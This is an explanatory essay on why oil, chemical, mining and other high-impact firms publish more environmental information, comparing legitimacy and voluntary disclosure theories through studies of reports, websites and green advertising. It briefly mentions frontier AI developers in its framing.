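# Why oil, chemical and mining firms disclose the most about the environment, and whether frontier AI resembles them

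## High-impact industries and two theories of why firms disclose

Corporate environmental disclosure is what a company publishes about its effects on the environment, whether in its annual report, a separate sustainability report, regulatory filings or on its website. Accounting researchers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in countries where the law left firms a good deal of choice about what to publish. Large firms tend to publish more than small ones, and firms in oil, chemicals, mining and similar industries tend to publish more than firms whose work does less damage. Hackston and Milne (1996), for example, found both patterns in New Zealand, but no link between disclosure and profitability.

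Companies in heavily polluting industries disclose the most about the environment, even though they have the most to hide. Legitimacy theory says that firms disclose to keep or regain public acceptance, so those under the most suspicion disclose the most. Voluntary disclosure theory says instead that firms disclose when they have good news and want credit for it. Many papers treat evidence for one theory as evidence against the other. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, present the same puzzle because they also publish at length about the dangers of what they make.

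### Where researchers draw the line

A high-impact industry is one whose ordinary operations carry large environmental or safety risks. Many papers say "environmentally sensitive industry" instead, and researchers draw up their own lists of which industries qualify. *Environmental Reporting on the Internet by America's Toxic 100* (Cho and Roberts, 2008) chose industries by their standard US classification codes. *Determinants of Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosure Ratings by Spanish Listed Firms* (Reverte) added utilities. *Disclosures in Corporate Environmental Reports* (Jupe, 2005), which studied the 200 largest British companies, included transport and construction but not metals.

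| Industry | Cho and Roberts (US) | Reverte (Spain) | Jupe (UK) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mining, oil | yes | yes | yes |
| Chemicals | yes, except drugs | yes | yes |
| Paper or forestry | yes | yes | yes |
| Metals | yes | yes | no |
| Electricity | no | yes | yes |
| Transport, construction | no | no | yes |
| Food | no | no | no |

Disagreements about which industries count as high-impact matter because most studies reduce industry to a single yes or no. An airline is high-impact in Jupe's data and low-impact in Reverte's. In Jupe's sample, 42 of the 53 high-impact firms (79%) issued a separate social or environmental report, against 85 of the 147 others (58%). To take an invented but plausible example, if ten of the 53 were transport companies and all ten issued a report, moving them to the other group would leave 32 of 43 (74%) against 95 of 157 (61%). The gap would shrink from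 21 percentage points to about 14. Reclassification can matter even more in smaller samples. Reverte had 46 observations over two years, 21 of them in the high-impact group, so reclassifying one or two companies could change the result.

The food industry raises the opposite worry. All three lists leave it in the comparison group, although food processors run factories and handle chemicals. The more such firms are counted as clean, the more likely a study is to understate the real difference between the groups.

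The lists of high-impact industries also partly reflect who gets criticised. Reverte's criterion was the risk of criticism that comes with a high environmental impact, and Jupe drew on an earlier Australian scheme built from the complaints of environmental groups. Such lists suit a test of legitimacy theory, which is about public pressure, but they make it hard to tell whether firms are responding to the pollution or to the critics.

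### Counting disclosure and measuring performance

The simplest way to measure disclosure is by volume. Researchers count words, sentences or pages, or lay a grid over each page and count the cells that environmental material fills. Jupe used a grid of 25 rows and four columns to measure photographs and charts as well as text. The choice of unit doesn't seem to matter much, since Hackston and Milne found that page and sentence counts were highly correlated.

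Checklists measure breadth instead. Cho and Roberts gave each company website one point for each of 21 environmental topics it covered, so a single line on a topic earned as much as ten pages. Other scores are meant to measure quality, and a firm that discloses a lot can still do badly on them. In *The Relationship between Sustainability Performance and Sustainability Disclosure*, Hummel and Schlick checked 14 environmental and social indicators for each of 195 European companies. A company-wide figure that met the minimum requirements of the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used set of reporting guidelines, counted as high-quality disclosure. Anything vaguer or less complete counted as low-quality.

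Performance, or what a firm does rather than what it publishes, is harder to measure. Early American studies relied on a non-profit organisation's ratings, which covered only four industries. Most later American work uses the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that Congress created in 1986, two years after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The register now covers 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* Plants above certain thresholds must report every year how much of each chemical they release to air, water and land, and how much they recycle or treat. In 2006, according to Cho and Roberts, a plant had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and either made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical a year or used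 more than 10,000 pounds in some other way.

Reporting is mandatory, so a firm cannot stay out of the register because its numbers look bad. That makes the data far better than anything a company volunteers. They still have gaps that bear on the industries in question:

- The register covered only manufacturing at first. EPA added seven sectors in 1997, and until then mines and power stations did not report.
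- Refineries report, since they count as manufacturing, but the covered sectors that Cho and Roberts list do not include oil wells.
- Cars and other mobile sources are outside it, so a haulage company can look clean while its lorries burn diesel all day.
- Carbon dioxide is not one of the listed chemicals.

The register also records releases by weight, and a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. Cho and Roberts therefore used a score from the Political Economy Research Institute at the University of Massachusetts. The institute adds up the air releases from each company's plants, weighted by toxicity and by the number of people exposed.

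Commercial ratings are the other common measure of environmental performance, and a worse one for this purpose. Delmas and Doctori Blass, in *Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance*, showed that companies rate very differently depending on whether the rater looks at toxic releases and legal compliance or at the quality of policies and disclosure. A score of the second kind can't show whether clean firms disclose more, because it already counts disclosure. Membership of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a stock index of supposedly sustainable companies, is also a doubtful measure. Cho, Maurice and colleagues (2016), in their review *Is Environmental Disclosure Good for the Environment?*, cite evidence that worse performers were more likely to be members. Hummel and Schlick got similar results when they used membership as a second measure of good performance, but because of this problem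 those results add less support than they seem to.

### Legitimacy theory

The argument starts from a social contract in which society lets a company operate and the company, in return, behaves in ways society finds acceptable. According to Cho (2007), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Strategic Use of Accounting Information*, a firm's legitimacy is threatened when people notice a discrepancy between what it does and what they expect of it. This also threatens the firm itself, because customers can boycott it, neighbours can sue it and governments can tighten the rules. Managers respond by trying to close the gap, and publishing environmental information is one way to do that.

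A firm can close the gap without changing its conduct. Jupe summarises four strategies that the accounting scholar Lindblom described in 1994, of which only the first requires the firm to have improved. A firm can tell the public about real improvements. It can try to change how the public sees its conduct while leaving the conduct as it is, or draw attention away to something more appealing, such as community projects. It can also try to change what the public expects of it.

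O'Donovan (2002), in *Environmental disclosures in the annual report*, interviewed senior staff at three large Australian companies and distinguished between gaining, maintaining and repairing legitimacy. Maintaining legitimacy probably matters most for explaining differences between industries. An oil company can be under suspicion without having had a spill, so it has reason to keep disclosing in years without one. It may even suffer for a rival's spill if outsiders cannot tell the two companies apart and so judge the industry as a whole.

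The theory predicts that firms disclose more when they face a greater threat. The threat comes from at least two sources, a firm's industry and its own environmental record, so a firm with a poor record in a high-impact industry should disclose a great deal.

The theory's weakness is that "threat" is defined loosely enough to fit any outcome. A firm under pressure may publish more, but if it publishes nothing, someone can always say that it judged silence safer. Cho and colleagues relay a similar complaint, that "society" lumps together groups with different values and amounts of power. Long histories of single firms have not settled whether the theory holds either. Jupe recounts that a study of the mining company BHP from 1885 to 1985 found the theory mostly inadequate, while another team that studied 1983 to 1997 found support for it. The theory has stronger support when researchers measure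 the pressure separately. Reverte counted articles about each company in the Spanish business press and found that press coverage alone accounted for 34% of the variation in disclosure ratings, compared with 19% for size and 16% for industry.

### Voluntary disclosure theory

In this theory, firms disclose mainly to investors. The reasoning comes from economics, and Cho and colleagues trace it to papers by Verrecchia (1983) and Dye (1985).

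Suppose five firms release 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tonnes of a pollutant. Investors know the range but not which firm is which, so they assume every silent firm releases the average, 30 tonnes. The firms at 10 and 20 therefore gain by publishing their figures. Investors now know that the three silent firms average 40, so the firm at 30 gains by publishing too. The last two average 45, so the firm at 40 also publishes. Investors can then infer that the remaining firm releases 50 tonnes, even if it stays silent.

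In practice the chain stops early. Publishing costs money and may help competitors, so a firm only slightly better than the average silent firm may not bother. Investors may also be unsure whether a silent firm has the figures, which makes silence less damaging for bad firms. The theory still predicts that better performers disclose more and worse performers disclose less or nothing.

Voluntary disclosure theory holds only for information that outsiders can trust. A dirty firm can publish a pledge to care for the planet as easily as a clean one can, so investors learn nothing from the pledge. Falsely reporting low emissions is harder because it carries legal and commercial risks. Hummel and Schlick therefore apply the theory mainly to high-quality disclosure.

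On its own, the theory does little to explain why oil companies as a group publish more than retailers. The original argument concerns firms that investors would otherwise confuse with one another, and investors can already tell an oil company from a retailer. One can stretch the theory to cover differences between industries by arguing that where pollution could mean large clean-up bills, investors care more about which firms are clean, so staying silent hurts a firm more.

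### Comparing industries and comparing firms

This suggests how both theories can be right. Suppose a dirty refiner publishes 40 pages on the environment and a clean one publishes 60, while a dirty retailer publishes 5 and a clean one publishes 10. The refiners publish far more than the retailers, as legitimacy theory predicts, but within each industry the cleaner firm publishes more, as voluntary disclosure theory predicts. A researcher who pooled all four firms without accounting for industry would probably conclude that heavier polluters disclose more, while one who looked only at refiners would conclude that cleaner firms do.

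Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, studied 191 firms from the five most polluting American industries and found that the better environmental performers disclosed more. This supports voluntary disclosure theory as an explanation of differences among polluting firms. It cannot be evidence against legitimacy theory as an explanation of why polluting industries disclose so much, because the sample includes no cleaner industries for comparison.

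The two theories conflict within an industry, where legitimacy theory predicts that the firm with the worst record will disclose most. *The role of environmental disclosures as tools of legitimacy* (Cho and Patten, 2007) sorted firms of similar size by industry and performance, and Cho and colleagues report that it found more disclosure both in high-impact industries and among worse performers. Cho and Roberts repeated the design with 76 company websites in four groups of 19. On their 21-point checklist, high-impact firms among the 100 worst toxic polluters averaged 5.11, and other high-impact firms averaged 3.47. Outside the high-impact industries, the averages were 5.26 for firms among the 100 worst polluters and 2.74 for the rest. Disclosure differed clearly with a firm's own record but not significantly with its industry.

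That last result probably shouldn't be taken as evidence that there is no puzzle to explain. Every company in the sample came from a list of firms with toxic releases on the federal register, so even the "low-impact" group contained only firms with such releases. Cho and Roberts also dropped companies whose websites had no environmental information. If low-impact firms are more often silent, that step removed part of the difference they were looking for.

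Even a study that controls for industry may do so only roughly. If it uses a single yes-or-no variable for high-impact industries, it treats a paper mill and an oil refinery as the same kind of business, so a comparison within the high-impact group is still partly a comparison between industries. This may be one reason the findings look so inconsistent. When Cho and colleagues combined 16 studies covering 2,672 companies, the average correlation between disclosure and performance was 0.013, which is close to zero. Whether a sample included high-impact firms did not explain the disagreement among the studies, though 16 studies are few for such a test. The test is also not quite the same as checking whether each study compared firms with their direct competitors.

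Hummel and Schlick did make that comparison, by scaling performance from worst to best within each industry group. Good performers published more high-quality information, and poor performers published more low-quality information. So both theories may hold even among direct competitors, each for a different type of disclosure. But with this scaling, the cleanest firm in a dirty industry can score as well as the cleanest firm in a clean one, so the result doesn't explain why the dirty industry as a whole publishes so much.

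## How much more high-impact industries report

*Exposure, legitimacy, and social disclosure* (Patten, 1991) was an early test of whether a firm's industry predicts how much it discloses. Among American companies in the 1980s, larger firms and firms in high-impact industries disclosed more about their social and environmental effects, while profitability made no clear difference. The result on profitability matters because profit is the obvious alternative to public suspicion as an explanation, since more profitable firms can more easily pay for reports.

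In *Some determinants of social and environmental disclosures in New Zealand companies*, Hackston and Milne (1996) repeated the test using 1992 data on the 50 largest companies listed in New Zealand and got the same results. They improved on Patten's measure by measuring the amount of disclosure as a continuous quantity, in both pages and sentences. They also found tentative evidence that companies also listed on an overseas stock exchange disclosed more.

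Studies of this kind often divide industries into "high-profile" and "low-profile", which isn't quite the same as dirty and clean. *Social and Environmental Reporting and the Co-creation of Corporate Legitimacy* (Bhattacharyya and Agbola, 2018) lists forestry and paper, cars, airlines, mining, metals, oil and chemicals as high-profile. These industries supposedly share prominence with consumers, intense competition and political risk. Most of them also pollute heavily, but some of the apparent effect of being in a dirty industry could come from being well known.

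### Telling industry apart from size

Oil companies in particular tend to be very large. The accounting firm KPMG's survey *The move to mandatory reporting* (2024) covered the 100 largest companies in each of 58 countries and territories. Oil and gas companies made up 5% of those 5,800 firms but 12% of the 250 largest in the world. Large firms disclose more whatever their industry, so some of the apparent effect of industry may be an effect of size.

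Suppose every large company publishes 30 pages on the environment and every small one publishes 10, regardless of industry. There are ten oil companies, eight of them large, and ten retailers, two of them large. The oil companies then average 26 pages and the retailers 14. A researcher who compared the averages would find a gap of 12 pages between the industries, but differences in company size would explain all of it.

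One remedy is to match firms by size. Large oil companies and large retailers both publish 30 pages, so the gap disappears. If oil companies did publish five extra pages each, the raw averages would be 31 and 14, and matching would recover the true gap of five. But matching leaves most of the data unused. With only two large retailers and two small oil companies, the researcher can form four pairs and has to drop the other 12 companies.

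Regression keeps all 20 firms. It finds the formula that best predicts each firm's pages from its size and industry, which here would be 10 pages, plus 20 if the firm is large, plus five if it is an oil company. Those five pages are the industry gap with size held constant. But the researcher has to assume that being large adds the same 20 pages for a retailer as for an oil company. If that assumption is wrong and the two groups barely overlap in size, the estimated gap can be badly off.

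Neither method establishes what company size measures. Big companies attract more scrutiny, so legitimacy theorists treat size as another measure of public pressure. But big companies also already have specialist staff and reporting systems, as *Determinants of Social and Environmental Accounting Information Disclosure* (Chand, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out, so each extra page costs them less.

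### The gap in American annual reports

The most useful figures on the size of the gap come from Cho, Michelon and colleagues, in *CSR Disclosure*. They compared a survey of 1977 annual reports by the accounting firm Ernst & Ernst with 2010 reports from a similar set of companies, which they scored on the same checklist. All the companies were industrial firms from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. They counted mining and other extraction, paper, chemicals, petroleum and metals as high-impact industries, which included 77 of the 205 companies in the 1977 sample.

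Seven topics on the checklist concerned the environment or energy, such as pollution control and the energy efficiency of products. In 1977 the average company covered two of them. Companies in high-impact industries covered about one more topic (0.97) than other companies of the same size. If the two groups were similar in size, their averages would be roughly 2.6 and 1.7 topics. Size also had a large effect, with each place further down the revenue ranking associated with about 0.008 fewer topics. Being in a high-impact industry therefore made about as much difference as ranking 120 places higher in a list of 205.

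The checklist also had 18 social topics, including employee training, the employment of minorities and support for education and the arts. Companies in high-impact industries covered no more of these than other companies did, so whatever makes them disclose more seems to be specific to the environment. That fits legitimacy theory fairly well, since these companies are attacked over their environmental record, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that they have more to report about the environment.

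These figures probably understate the difference between, say, an oil company and a bank. Cho and colleagues' samples include no banks, utilities, transport companies or retailers, so the comparison group is mostly other manufacturers, many of which also pollute.

### Spanish ratings and New Zealand websites

Reverte's Spanish study used ratings from a network of 14 organisations, including charities, trade unions and consumer groups, which scored each company's social and environmental disclosure from 0 to 4. The average score was 1.15 and the highest was 1.94. Firms in high-impact industries scored 0.39 points higher than the others. They accounted for 15 of the 23 observations above the median and only 6 of the 23 below it. Press coverage explained more of the variation in scores than either company size or industry.

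The gap fell to 0.25 points once Reverte controlled for size, press coverage, profitability and three other characteristics. The p-value was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Press coverage is a likelier cause of the drop than size, because high-impact firms got more of it (a correlation of 0.37), while industry and size were almost unrelated in this sample (0.06). High-impact firms also differed from the rest in their debts and ownership, which may have contributed.

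The smaller figure, which holds press coverage constant, may understate the effect of industry on disclosure. Newspapers may write about a power company because it burns coal, and the company may publish more because newspapers write about it. Holding coverage constant would then remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. However, it isn't clear that the coverage comes first. When Reverte replaced the current year's coverage with the previous year's, it no longer predicted disclosure significantly. None of these estimates is precise, because there are so few observations and most are presumably the same companies counted twice.

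Annual reports are mainly for shareholders, whereas any company can publish cheaply to everyone on its own website, so the gap might be smaller online. *Towards a Model for Measuring Prominence of Web-based Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosures* reports a test of this on 65 listed New Zealand companies, each worth more than NZ$150 million. Each company's score measured how prominent its social and environmental material was, based on the material's location, sources, accessibility and extent.

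Companies of all kinds and sizes published environmental information on their websites, but mining and construction, energy, and transport scored above average on all four measures. Some less sensitive industries, such as financial services and media, were giving the environment more prominence. Cheap online publishing evidently hadn't removed the gap, though it may have helped other industries start catching up.

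### Results that do not fit

Campbell, Craven and Shrives (2003), in *Voluntary social reporting in three FTSE sectors*, followed five British companies in three industries from 1975 to 1997. They chose the companies by how sinful they thought the public considered each one, a broader criterion than pollution. Legitimacy theory seemed to explain disclosure in some cases but not others.

Campbell and colleagues attribute the mixed results partly to perception, since managers may not be responding to the threats that researchers have in mind. They also note that companies have a growing choice of places to publish. A company that moves its environmental material from the annual report to a separate one appears to disclose less if the researcher reads only annual reports. That criticism applies to much of the early evidence, although it doesn't establish whether the industry gap is overstated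 or understated. If high-impact firms were the first to publish separate reports, counting only annual reports would make the gap look too small.

Five companies are too few to show whether industry generally predicts disclosure, since one chairman with strong views could change the result for a whole industry. Following them for 23 years is still worthwhile, because industries can differ on average even when many individual firms don't fit the pattern.

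The Indian evidence is a more direct challenge. Bhattacharyya and Agbola scored 312 annual reports, half for 2012 and half for 2014, on a checklist of 35 social and environmental items. A company got two points for an item if it gave figures, one if it only described the subject and none if it omitted it. They compared three industries with a small group of other companies, holding constant size, age, profitability, debt, foreign sales and whether the company was a household name.

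| Difference from other companies, in points | Environmental | Social | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals | +2.4 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| Forestry and paper | +3.5 | +1.3 | +4.6 |
| Industrial transport | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 (not significant) |

Chemical and paper companies behaved as legitimacy theory predicts. Their lead on the environment was large relative to the average environmental score of 6.0. They also led on social topics, unlike the American firms in 1977. Transport companies scored lower on the environment, higher on social topics and about the same overall. Size can't explain their environmental shortfall, because they were slightly larger than the rest of the sample and larger companies disclosed more. A comparison that ignored size would have understated the shortfall.

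Bhattacharyya and Agbola conclude that legitimacy theory alone can't explain disclosure in developing countries. They argue that campaign groups, the public and the government put less pressure on companies in India. The transport result is weak support for this argument, though it may be true. The comparison group had only 30 reports, from 15 companies. The study also set out to sample environmentally sensitive industries, so the "other" companies may not have been especially clean. The result might mean only that transport firms disclosed less than some other firms with large environmental impacts.

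Their explanation for the transport result, that environmental disclosure requires investment in cleaner operations, is also weak, because chemical companies face the same expense and disclosed more. A simpler possibility is that transport doesn't belong in the high-impact group, as Reverte's list implies. Yet transport companies were among the most prominent disclosers on New Zealand websites, so its classification may depend on the country or on what the companies carry and how.

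The early finding about profits hasn't held up everywhere. More profitable companies disclosed more in the Indian sample, and Chand and colleagues found that more profitable New Zealand companies were more likely to publish figures. This barely weakens the case for an industry gap, because chemical and paper companies still disclosed much more when Bhattacharyya and Agbola held profitability constant.

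### Whether the gap has narrowed

KPMG found that 96% of the world's 250 largest companies reported on sustainability in 2024, up from 35% in 1999. Only 11 did not, nine of them Chinese, so industries can hardly differ in whether their largest companies report at all.

Of the 5,800 companies in the wider survey, 79% reported, which leaves more room for differences between industries. Forestry and paper had the highest rate, at 89%, followed by the car industry at 86% and utilities at 85%. Healthcare had the lowest, at 67%. Industries ranked similarly by the share of companies that put sustainability information in their annual reports. The car industry had the highest share, at 72%, followed by oil and gas and chemicals at 69% each and mining at 68%, while healthcare and retail were at 50%.

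Several high-impact industries are still ahead by a fair margin, but these are raw percentages, not adjusted for company size or country. Reporting varies far more by country than by industry. Every company surveyed in Japan reported, against 10% in Venezuela, so an industry with many Japanese firms would have a high reporting rate whatever it made. The survey also included only 63 forestry and paper companies, so the industry could have lost first place if three or four fewer had reported. The industry rates are for 2024 alone, so they don't show whether the differences used to be larger.

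Cho and colleagues' comparison of American reports from 1977 and 2010 can show how much more high-impact industries report, at least for large industrial firms. They used two environmental scores, one that counted the topics covered and one that measured how specific the information was. The second score gave three points for a sum of money, two for any other number and one for words alone, in each of two categories (environment and energy). The differences between industries in the table are adjusted for company size.

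| | 1977 | 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of topics, out of 7 | 2.04 | 4.92 |
| Extra topics in high-impact industries | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Average specificity score, out of 6 | 2.64 | 4.29 |
| Extra points in high-impact industries | 1.24 | 0.52 |

Disclosure rose sharply, and the gaps between high-impact and other firms in topics covered and in specificity both shrank. Only the fall in the specificity gap was statistically significant, so the smaller gap in topics could be chance. The change in topics looks larger in proportional terms. If the groups were similar in size, high-impact firms went from covering over 50% more topics than other firms to about 15% more.

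Cho and colleagues think the specificity gap likely narrowed because separate sustainability reports became more common. By 2010, 122 of the 213 companies published one. Many of these reports follow the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines, which call for a good deal of environmental information from companies in any industry. American retailers, for instance, gave more space to the environment in their first separate reports than to any other category. When the researchers removed the companies with separate reports, the gap was no longer significantly smaller than in 1977. This supports their explanation, though removing more than half of the later sample also makes any change harder to detect.

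Some of the narrowing may come from the scoring. A company that reports a sum of money in both categories gets the full six points and can't score higher by disclosing more. As the average rises towards that maximum, the leaders have less room to stay ahead. The two samples also had only 71 companies in common, so part of the change could reflect which companies were sampled.

A rougher comparison comes from New Zealand, where Chand and colleagues returned to the 50 largest listed companies for 2011 to 2017. By then, 84% of company-years included a description of social or environmental matters, and 74% included figures. Companies in high-profile industries were no more likely than others to publish descriptions, but more likely to publish figures. With size and several other characteristics held constant, service companies were more likely than energy companies to publish descriptions.

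This is suggestive, since industry clearly mattered in the same market in 1992, but Hackston and Milne counted pages and sentences, while Chand and colleagues recorded only whether each kind of information appeared. The New Zealand results also differ from the American ones. High-impact industries in New Zealand kept their lead in publishing numbers, whereas in the United States their lead clearly shrank only on the score that rewards numbers. The different scoring may explain this. A company could earn most of the points on the American scale with a single figure in each category, and by 2010 even firms in cleaner industries would often have had one.

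The gap has therefore probably narrowed in whether firms report and perhaps in how many subjects they cover, but it may not have narrowed in how much they write. An oil company and a retailer can both publish sustainability reports that cover all seven environmental topics but differ in length by 50 pages. Testing whether the difference in length has shrunk would require repeating Hackston and Milne's page counts on current disclosures, including separate reports and websites.

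## Green claims in advertising, industry by industry

Companies advertise mainly to sell to customers, so the industries that publish the most about the environment in their reports may not make the most green claims in their ads. The best evidence comes from the UK, where the advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), collected 7.7 million online ads between September and November 2025. About 1% of them made an environmental claim, according to the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2026). The rate was 16% for utilities (water, electricity and gas), 7% for waste disposal and recycling, and 5% for natural resource extraction (mining, oil and gas). Every other sector was below 3%.

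The advertising evidence only partly supports the pattern in company reports. Transport, which also pollutes heavily, was below the average, and some sectors may have ranked high simply because they had greener products to sell.

### How the ASA counted claims

A machine-learning model first removed ads with no environmental theme. A large language model then identified which of the remaining ads made environmental claims and extracted the wording. A final step sorted the claims into absolute ones, such as "eco-friendly" or "carbon neutral", and comparative ones, such as "greener" or "lower emissions".

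The ASA checked the results against ads that people had labelled. About 87% of the flagged ads contained a green claim, but the system found only about 63% of the ads that had one. Correcting for both errors would raise the total from 61,000 ads to about 84,000, or 1.1% of the sample, so the overall figure is still a reasonable estimate.

The system probably missed more green claims in some sectors than in others, which would skew comparisons between industries. It caught 93% of ads containing "plastic free" and 88% of those containing "biodegradable", which are mostly claims about goods and packaging. Phrases like "save money on energy bills" were harder to classify because experts disagree about whether they are environmental claims. The true rate for utilities could therefore be above 16%.

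The sorting of advertisers into sectors is less reliable. ASA staff sorted the 100 largest advertisers by hand, which covered about 45% of the ads. An AI model sorted the others and got 74% of advertisers right. It saw only the ad itself, so a green claim could influence the sector it chose. For example, it could mistake another company advertising renewable electricity for a utility. Utilities had only 9,500 ads in the sample, so such mistakes could noticeably inflate their rate of green claims. They are unlikely to explain most of it, though, because energy suppliers and water companies seem to have placed roughly three-quarters of the sector's green ads.

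### What the utilities were selling

The figure for waste and recycling is weak evidence about reputation, because a company that advertises recycling makes an environmental claim just by describing its service. The ASA accepts that many of these ads counted as green by definition.

Utilities have a milder version of the same problem. The ASA used an experimental method to group utilities' 1,500 green ads by content. About 46% promoted renewable energy tariffs or similar services, including 12% from a single supplier. Another 15% offered home upgrades such as heat pumps and insulation, and 16% came from water companies' campaigns to save water. Excluding the tariff ads would lower the rate for utilities from 16% to about 9%, and also excluding the ads for upgrades and saving water would lower it to about 4%.

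That is still well above the average for all sectors, but it is based on about 350 ads, some of them from related businesses, such as firms that wanted to lease land for renewable energy projects. The comparison is also a bit unfair to utilities, because removing green products from other sectors would lower their rates too. Still, much of the utilities' lead seems to come from what they sell. A legitimacy theorist could reply that suppliers offer green tariffs partly because of public pressure, and the ASA's data can't rule that out.

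Energy producers are a better test, since many of their ads concerned the company rather than a product. The ASA counted them separately from mining companies and found green claims in 75 of their 900 ads, or 8%. Some ads presented the advertiser as supporting the energy transition with offshore wind and carbon capture while it continued to supply oil and gas. Others announced net-zero targets or promised to train people for new jobs. However, with only 75 ads, one company's campaign could account for most of them, and the ASA also counts renewable companies as energy companies.

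### Why transport is different

About 5,000 of the 2 million transport and travel ads (0.25%) made an environmental claim, about a third of the average rate. The sector includes travel agents and car dealers, so it is a poor match for the transport industry in studies of company reports. The ASA didn't publish a total for airline ads, so there is no way to calculate how often airlines make green claims.

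The green ads came largely from the cleaner end of the sector. Coach and train companies placed over a third of them, while ads for flights made up less than 7%. One coach company, which advertised its lower emissions compared with flying, placed 26%. This fits voluntary disclosure theory better than legitimacy theory, because the companies with good news were the ones advertising it.

Airlines also have a reason to say little about the environment. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Oil and gas majors stick to their guns on climate advertising* (2025), KLM's climate advertising was found misleading in the Netherlands, and European regulators have clarified the rules for aviation, food and clothing. The ASA had recently contacted the airline behind most of the flight ads in its sample. Companies may say less about the environment when a regulator checks each claim, even though public pressure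 might lead them to say more.

### Absolute and comparative claims

The ASA treated absolute claims as riskier than comparative ones because they need stronger evidence, but it did not judge whether any of the ads broke its rules. The last column below is the product of the two before it and shows how common absolute claims were among all the ads in a sector.

| Sector | Ads | Share with a green claim | Share of green claims that were absolute | Share of all ads with an absolute claim |
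| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilities | 9,500 | 16% | 59% | 9% |
| Homes and construction | 300,000 | 2% | 69% | 1.6% |
| Food and agriculture | 145,000 | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Fashion retail | 614,000 | 1.5% | 94% | 1.4% |
| Transport and travel | 2 million | 0.25% | 68% | 0.2% |
| All sectors | 7.7 million | 0.8% | 75% | 0.6% |

Utilities' green claims seem the most carefully worded. But utilities make so many of them that their ads are over four times as likely as food ads to contain an absolute claim.

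Comparative claims can mislead too, particularly about gas. De Franceschi, Keirsbilck and colleagues (2026), in *Misleading Environmental Claims in the EU Energy Sector*, a study from the Belgian university KU Leuven, assessed claims on energy suppliers' websites under EU consumer law. They considered it misleading to say without further detail that natural gas pollutes much less than oil or coal, partly because methane leaks can make gas about as bad for the climate as coal. They also found problems with four other kinds of claim:

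- generic descriptions, such as "green energy";
- claims that carbon offsets cancel out a customer's emissions;
- "halo" claims, which use one green activity to make a whole product or company look green;
- promises about the future, such as net zero by 2050, without a credible plan.

Regulators hold green claims to a stricter standard in heavily polluting industries, where companies also have the most to gain from a greener image. Dutch guidance, for example, tells clothing and fossil fuel companies to take extra care, because a green claim can more easily mislead when the product does a lot of harm.

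This is a legal opinion about selected examples, so it can't show how often suppliers make such claims. It also has a campaigning purpose. The researchers wrote it for BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups whose *Switching off greenwashing* describes a complaint by consumer groups against ENGIE, Eni Plenitude, Shell and TotalEnergies. Courts do not always agree with this strict reading. The Spanish oil company Repsol won a case over slogans that included "an energy company committed to a sustainable world". De Franceschi and colleagues object to that decision because they think courts shouldn't rely entirely on surveys that the defendant commissioned.

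### What the ASA's sample leaves out

Chemicals, paper and metals are among the industries that stand out in company reports, but none has its own sector in the ASA's data. They sell mostly to other businesses, and the ASA removed ads aimed at businesses. The ASA studied only online ads, so its data doesn't cover television or newspapers, and it also left out YouTube and social media. When large companies advertise themselves rather than a product, they probably use those channels more than search results.

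*Seeing Green* (Gupta, Bagnara and colleagues, 2023) partly fills the gap for social media. Volunteers in Australia installed a browser plug-in that recorded the ads in their Facebook feeds, and the researchers picked out those with environmental claims. Energy companies accounted for 19% of volunteers' views of commercial green ads in 2022, the largest share of any industry, followed by household products at 14%.

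However, these are shares of all green ads, which depend heavily on how much each industry advertises. In the ASA's data, utilities had the highest rate of green claims but placed only about 2.5% of all green ads, while fashion retailers placed about 15%. Energy companies probably didn't place close to a fifth of all Facebook ads in Australia, so they likely made green claims at an unusually high rate. But we can't tell from the Australian figures how high that rate was.

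### Oil companies' messages and their investments

InfluenceMap's *Big Oil's Real Agenda on Climate Change 2022* (2022) covers the channels that the ASA missed, but only for five companies. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, examined 3,421 public messages that BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell and TotalEnergies issued in 2021. It found at least one green claim in 60% of them and a claim promoting oil and gas in 23%. The companies planned to put only 12% of their 2022 capital spending into low-carbon activities. Gizmodo's *Oil Companies Want You to Buy Their New ‘Green’ Image* (2022) reports that Shell had the widest gap between claims and spending, with green claims in 70% of its messages and 10% of its spending on low-carbon work.

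These messages included press releases and speeches, so the 60% is not a rate for paid advertising. InfluenceMap also defined green claims broadly, counting messages that promoted fossil gas as part of a clean energy solution (*Energy majors exaggerating green performance*, 2022).

A more basic problem with comparing 60% and 12% is that companies don't normally divide their publicity in proportion to their investment. A carmaker might feature electric cars in most of its ads because they are new, even if they make up a tenth of its sales, and every ad could be accurate. So the mismatch doesn't establish that any particular message was false. But it does show that someone who knew these companies only through their publicity would badly misjudge where their money goes, which is the concern behind the rules on halo claims. Researchers who build greenwashing scores from company reports similarly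 compare what companies say with what they do.

### What drives oil companies' promotional spending

Brulle, Aronczyk and Carmichael (2019), in *Corporate promotion and climate change*, studied when oil companies spend more on promoting themselves. They used records of US corporate advertising spending by ExxonMobil, Shell, Chevron, BP and ConocoPhillips from 1986 to 2015, excluding ads for products or about specific political issues. In 2015 dollars, the five companies together spent about $35 million a year up to 1996, $102 million from 1997 to 2004, and $217 million from 2008.

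The researchers then compared changes in spending with changes in several possible causes, most of them measured a year earlier. When Congress dealt with ten more climate items, such as hearings or bills, than the year before, spending rose by about $7 million the following year. An extra 100 news reports on climate change predicted a rise of about $15 million. Congress and the media tended to focus on climate change at the same time, so the researchers had to test them in separate models and couldn't say which mattered more. Neither the oil industry's reputation nor public concern about climate change had a clear effect.

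These results support a version of legitimacy theory in which companies respond to the threat of new laws and bad press rather than to being disliked. But Brulle and colleagues had only 28 yearly observations and acknowledge that their measure of reputation was incomplete, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

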